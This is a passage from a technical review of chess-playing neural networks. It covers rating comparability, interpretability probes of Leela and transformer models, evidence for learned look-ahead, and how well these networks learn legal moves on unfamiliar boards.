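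The smallest Maia-3 predicts human moves nearly as well as Allie with about one-seventieth of the parameters. Monroe and colleagues argue that a move-text model has to rebuild the whole board at every token, while a network with one token per square can divide the work among its tokens. This explanation is plausible, but Maia-3 and Allie trained on different games, and predicting human moves is a different skill from playing well.

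Receiving the board also doesn't guarantee strong play. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* presents QUEEN, which combines a language model with a Leela network. In an early version, the researchers replaced the Leela network with text listing every piece and its square. The rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same value they gave another model that lost all its games. The model had trained on only about 8,400 explained moves by then, so a larger dataset might have helped.

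### Why the ratings don't convert

Because Elo ratings are relative, each study has to fix its scale by giving at least one player a known rating. Ruoss and colleagues fixed theirs by giving their largest transformer a rating of 2299, its Lichess rating against bots. If they had used its rating against people, Stockfish's tournament rating would be 3307 instead of 2711.

Adding a constant doesn't convert one rating scale to another either. Search raises Leela's rating above that of its policy network by 566 points in the tournament and by 396 points on Lichess, although the Lichess ratings come from only about 40 games each.

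The same opponent can have very different ratings on different scales. Without search, Braun's network scored 44% against Stockfish limited to 1,000 positions per move, which puts that opponent at about 1700 on Braun's scale. The QUEEN study rates Stockfish with the same limit at 2597 on a scale tied to Lichess. The Stockfish versions may differ, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 900 points.

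The rating of about 1400 for Karvonen's larger model comes from its 64% score against Stockfish at level 0, which Karvonen puts at about 1300. Junkin and Nathanson use 1320 for the same level, which would raise the model's rating to about 1420. Stockfish's strength also depends on its version and thinking time. The model's rating is useful for comparing it with models that played the same opponent under the same conditions, but subtracting that rating from 2895 doesn't measure the benefit of giving a model the board.

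A single rating can also hide uneven play. Junkin and Nathanson's PGN model was rated 2000 as White but lost every game as Black. If it plays both colours equally often, the formula gives an overall rating of about 1310 against an opponent rated 1320, and about 1850 against one rated 2203. The paper's overall rating of 1301 therefore depends heavily on the choice of opponents.

The same paper compares its unmasked FEN model's rating of about 2680 with the published model's 2895 and attributes the lower rating to shorter training. But the 2680 comes from games against Stockfish, while the 2895 comes from games against people. The published model's rating against bots is only 2299, so the comparison doesn't show that shorter training made the model weaker.

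The Lichess ratings against bots include one language model that reads games as PGN text, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. It reached a rating of 1755 over 181 games, 544 points below the largest FEN transformer. The two ratings are on the same scale, but the models differ in training data, targets and size as well as input.

### General-purpose language models in late 2026

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, from October 2026, tested three general-purpose models in 32 games each against eight engines and rated them on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. With high reasoning settings, Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6-Luna 1822. QUEEN, which has a built-in chess network, reached 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. The number of games was limited because a single game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15. As a result, each general-purpose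 model's rating has a standard error of roughly 90 points, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's lead over GPT-5.6-Sol could be due to chance. In a separate test on 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini-3.1-Pro's first move was a mistake in 11% of cases and GPT-5.6-Sol's in 13%, counting as a mistake any move that lowered winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. These models can work through possible continuations in text before they move, so their ratings aren't directly comparable with those of networks that choose a move in a single run.

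## What networks that see the board represent

A board-input network is given the position, so its activations can show what it learns about chess beyond the position itself. Its mistakes are also informative, because none can come from losing track of a piece earlier in the game.

### Human concepts

AlphaZero was trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations, and these concepts emerged during training. A probe can compute some simple concepts, such as whether a player has two bishops, directly from the board. But the network receives the board as input throughout training, so a rise in a probe's accuracy during training has to come from what the network has learned.

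A Princeton thesis, *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* (2026), found that most concepts in the Maia networks are easier to read at higher skill levels. It also gives preliminary evidence that, in both Maia and Leela, the layer where a concept is easiest to read comes earlier for simple concepts than for complex ones.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), used probes to look for six strategic concepts in the largest FEN transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained. The probes were 70 to 85% accurate in early layers but typically 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15, and the paper concludes that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. However, two of the three kinds of probe read the activations for the network's chosen move, and a move like b2b4 is already strong evidence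 of whether a position illustrates "advancement of a/b/c pawns". A simpler explanation for the drop may be that the deeper layers replace information about the move with a prediction of the game's result.

They also tested probes trained only on ordinary positions on 240 positions from Chess960 (Fischer random chess). The abstract gives the loss of accuracy as 10 to 20%, but the paper's results show losses of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Part of the loss may come from the probes' training rather than from the network.

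### Future moves inside Leela

A good move often depends on later positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela's policy network represents later moves when it runs once, without search. They used a 15-layer version fine-tuned to take only the current board as input. The network has one vector per square and scores each move from the final vectors of its start and target squares. They guessed that information about later moves would also be in the vectors of the squares where those moves take place.

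In the paper's example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its vector for h4 should affect the choice of that move.

They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied one square's vector at one layer from the altered run into the original one. The effect is the drop in the log odds of the correct move:

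log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

The alterations were chosen to change Leela's preferred move but barely affect a weaker network, so that the test would target calculations the weaker network can't do.

At layer 10, patching the square where the player's follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. As expected, patching the altered square itself or the target of the first move also had large effects. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

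Attention heads provide a second line of evidence. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up square back to the first move's target. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads attend along the paths of knights, bishops or rooks. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the follow-up square in the heads for the piece that lands there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

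For the third, they trained a probe to predict the follow-up move. Given the first move's target square t, it scores every square y by comparing two vectors:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h is a square's activation vector, and U, V and c are learned during training. The probe scored highest after layer 12, at 92%, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues describe this as predicting the best move two turns ahead, but the 92% is only for the square where the piece lands. A separate probe predicts the square it leaves.

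The positions are also far from typical. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela could solve but the weaker network could not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The selection makes sense, since it's hard to look for a future line without knowing which line to expect. But the 92% applies to difficult puzzles that Leela gets right, and is little evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

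### Look-ahead or long patterns

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that these results show a network using an algorithm. *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* describes an alternative in which a network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. At first the network would also predict the move in positions where the combination fails, but it would learn these exceptions with further training.

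Such a pattern also involves h4, so a probe could find h4 in the activations of a network that had only memorised the pattern. The attention results are harder to explain by memorisation, because they show information moving from the follow-up square along the paths of the piece that will stand there. But a network that had memorised enough patterns could move information along the same paths.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer solutions. Its abstract describes the network as processing positions "up to seven moves ahead", but this counts each side's moves separately and includes the one Leela is about to play, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. Probes found the seventh move's target square with low accuracy, though still more often than on a random network. Patching showed clear effects for the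 fifth move in some types of puzzle and almost none in others.

The layer-12 head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five, which suggests a reusable mechanism rather than a separate pattern for each depth. But Cruz says the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The head matters most for checkmates and for sacrifices that the opponent accepts immediately. In puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

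Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This shows that the network represents both lines, but not necessarily that it compares them. The probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability automatically raises the other's. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network computes different candidate moves largely in parallel.

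### Solutions that the last layers discard

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela fails. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 of these in which an intermediate layer already gave the right move. The researchers read a move from an intermediate layer by skipping all later layers and applying the network's normal output stage.

Look-ahead also seems to work in the puzzles Leela fails. The probe finds the follow-up move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved puzzles, and removing the layer-12 attention weight again makes the right move less likely. In 63.4% of the failed puzzles, the right move is still ranked first just before the final MLP. The solution usually involves a sacrifice, but Leela mostly plays a quiet move instead.

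The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. They steered the activations at layer 13 to make Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. They also ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, and it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. The training targets would therefore have favored the solution if these positions had come up in training.

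Lin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which their Leela network assigns a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that mates at once and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They trace this to features that give too much weight to a pawn's defensive role. A bad move is therefore poor evidence that a network, including a move-text model, failed to calculate the good one.

### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

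Leela can output only legal moves, so its moves can't show whether it has learned the rules, but its features follow the rules closely. In the network that Lin and colleagues studied, one feature is active only on squares that the player's knight can reach (100% precision) and is active on 61% of those squares (recall). A feature for the player's bishop has 98.7% precision and 86% recall. A feature for threats of immediate checkmate is much less exact, with 67% precision and 10% recall.

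*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) directly tests whether a network has learned the rules. The researchers trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move from a FEN string, and let it choose illegal moves. They removed from the training data all positions that require a promoted pawn, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. The table shows how the network did on familiar and unfamiliar positions.

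| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| More pieces of a type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The rules carried over better than the quality of play. The low match with Stockfish in starting positions is partly harmless, because many first moves are about equally good. But the network also seems to default to the same few moves. It played d2d4 or c2c4 in 72% of the Chess960 starting positions, while Stockfish adapted to the arrangement of the pieces and chose these moves in only 28%.

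In full games against five weak settings of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings were almost the same, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network but unlike Stockfish, rely on memorised openings and so also play worse in Chess960. However, the two ratings come from different mixes of opponents, with humans making up 14% in standard chess and 57% in Chess960. The network was worst at Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and came last in the tournament even though 96% of its moves were legal.

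During training, the network first learned to move only its own pieces, at least in the one puzzle the paper illustrates. Its top choice then became legal, first on familiar boards and then on unfamiliar ones. The total probability it gave to legal moves rose later, again on familiar boards first. Mészáros and colleagues describe this as learning all legal moves, but the total can reach 100% even if the network gives all its probability to one legal move.

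In the puzzles with promoted pieces, the network made four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces. There were 342 positions with a pin, so it moved illegally in about 1.2% of those and in none of the others.

### Whether tracking is the weak link

Models trained on move text make illegal moves more often after random openings. One hypothesis is that they have learned how the pieces move but do not accurately track where the pieces are. If so, a network that receives the board as input should not make illegal moves more often in unusual positions.

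The results of Mészáros and colleagues contradict the simple version of this. Their network made legal moves 99.36% of the time in Chess960 games. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 would be:

1 − 0.9936^40 ≈ 23%

That is close to the 24% of games in which Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model failed against random play after 20 random moves. The comparison is rough, because the games differ in length and the 24% includes games that the model ended too early. Still, giving a network the board doesn't make its moves reliably legal.

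The Chess960 starting positions are the most revealing case because they contain no checks or pins, and only pawns and knights can move. The paper's counts of first moves add up to 851 pawn advances and 74 knight moves in 959 positions. The remaining 34 moves match the number of illegal moves implied by the legal-move rate of 96.45%. The paper doesn't list them, but some could be moves like g1f3 with a bishop on g1, which would be legal from the usual starting position. If a model that sees only move text made such a move, it would look like proof that its internal board was wrong, but this network had the true board in its input, so it must have failed to use it.

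Promotions don't explain the remaining errors in standard games either, although Mészáros and colleagues suggest that they might. Only 0.29% of the positions in these games were of the kind missing from the network's training. At an error rate of about 2.8%, those positions would lead to illegal moves in 0.008% of all positions, a tenth of the 0.08% observed.

Tracking also fails. The supervised networks in *Chess-World-Model* made more mistakes on random games than on human ones. I think unfamiliar positions therefore make it harder both to work out the board and to apply the rules to it, and existing results don't show which problem contributes more to a move-text model's errors. Imitation of weak players is a less likely cause of illegal moves. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* uses it to explain poor moves after random openings, but Lichess doesn't let players make illegal moves,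 so its games contain none to imitate.

For a direct comparison, researchers could take the legal games in which Balogh and Jelasity's opponents forced an illegal move and give each final position, as a FEN string, to a board-input network of similar size trained on the same games as the language model. If an illegal move disappears, that would suggest the language model had lost track of the board, whereas one that remains would suggest a problem with learning the rules. Chess960 starting positions wouldn't work for this test because no legal game from the normal start leads to them.

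### Pins and the evidence from edits

Pins were hard to read from Karvonen and colleagues' 8-layer move-text model. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* looked for them in Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer. A linear probe detected pins much better than three baselines: the same task given only the raw piece placement, an untrained network, and random labels. Beating the first baseline shows that the network itself has computed something about pins.

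Edits along the pin direction changed the predicted values less than edits along the direction for alignment, meaning a king and a long-range piece on the same line. Every pin involves such an alignment, so the alignment direction isn't a neutral control. The result therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores pins, but a change in the output can't be attributed to pins in particular.

The measurement also exaggerated the importance of the change. Each of the network's 128 value bins is only about 0.8 percentage points wide. Suppose three moves have values of 61%, 58% and 55%, and an edit lowers all of them by two points. Every prediction lands in a new bin, but the first move is still the best. An edit can therefore change many of the network's values but, as the study found, rarely change the recommended move.

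Edits had their largest effect at a different layer from the one where the probe worked best, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters. The same was true of piece deletion in the 12-layer move-text model, so the mismatch doesn't seem to depend on whether a network receives moves or boards.

Researchers who judge an edit only by whether it changes or improves the output therefore need a control direction for a related property, because random directions are too weak a control. The edit that recovered Leela's failed puzzles did far better than random vectors, but edits for several concepts unrelated to safety also raised the solve rate, though by less.

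Predicting exactly what should change also helps. Removing a pin from the activations should make moves by the pinned piece more likely and leave most others unchanged. Ruoss and colleagues' value network can't be used to test this, because its scores for illegal moves are arbitrary. Mészáros and colleagues' network could be, since it assigns probabilities to illegal moves too, and its weights are public. For example, in the Ruoss-style input for the Ruy Lopez after 3...d6 4.O-O, removing the pin should raise the probability of c6d4, while an edit along the alignment direction should not.
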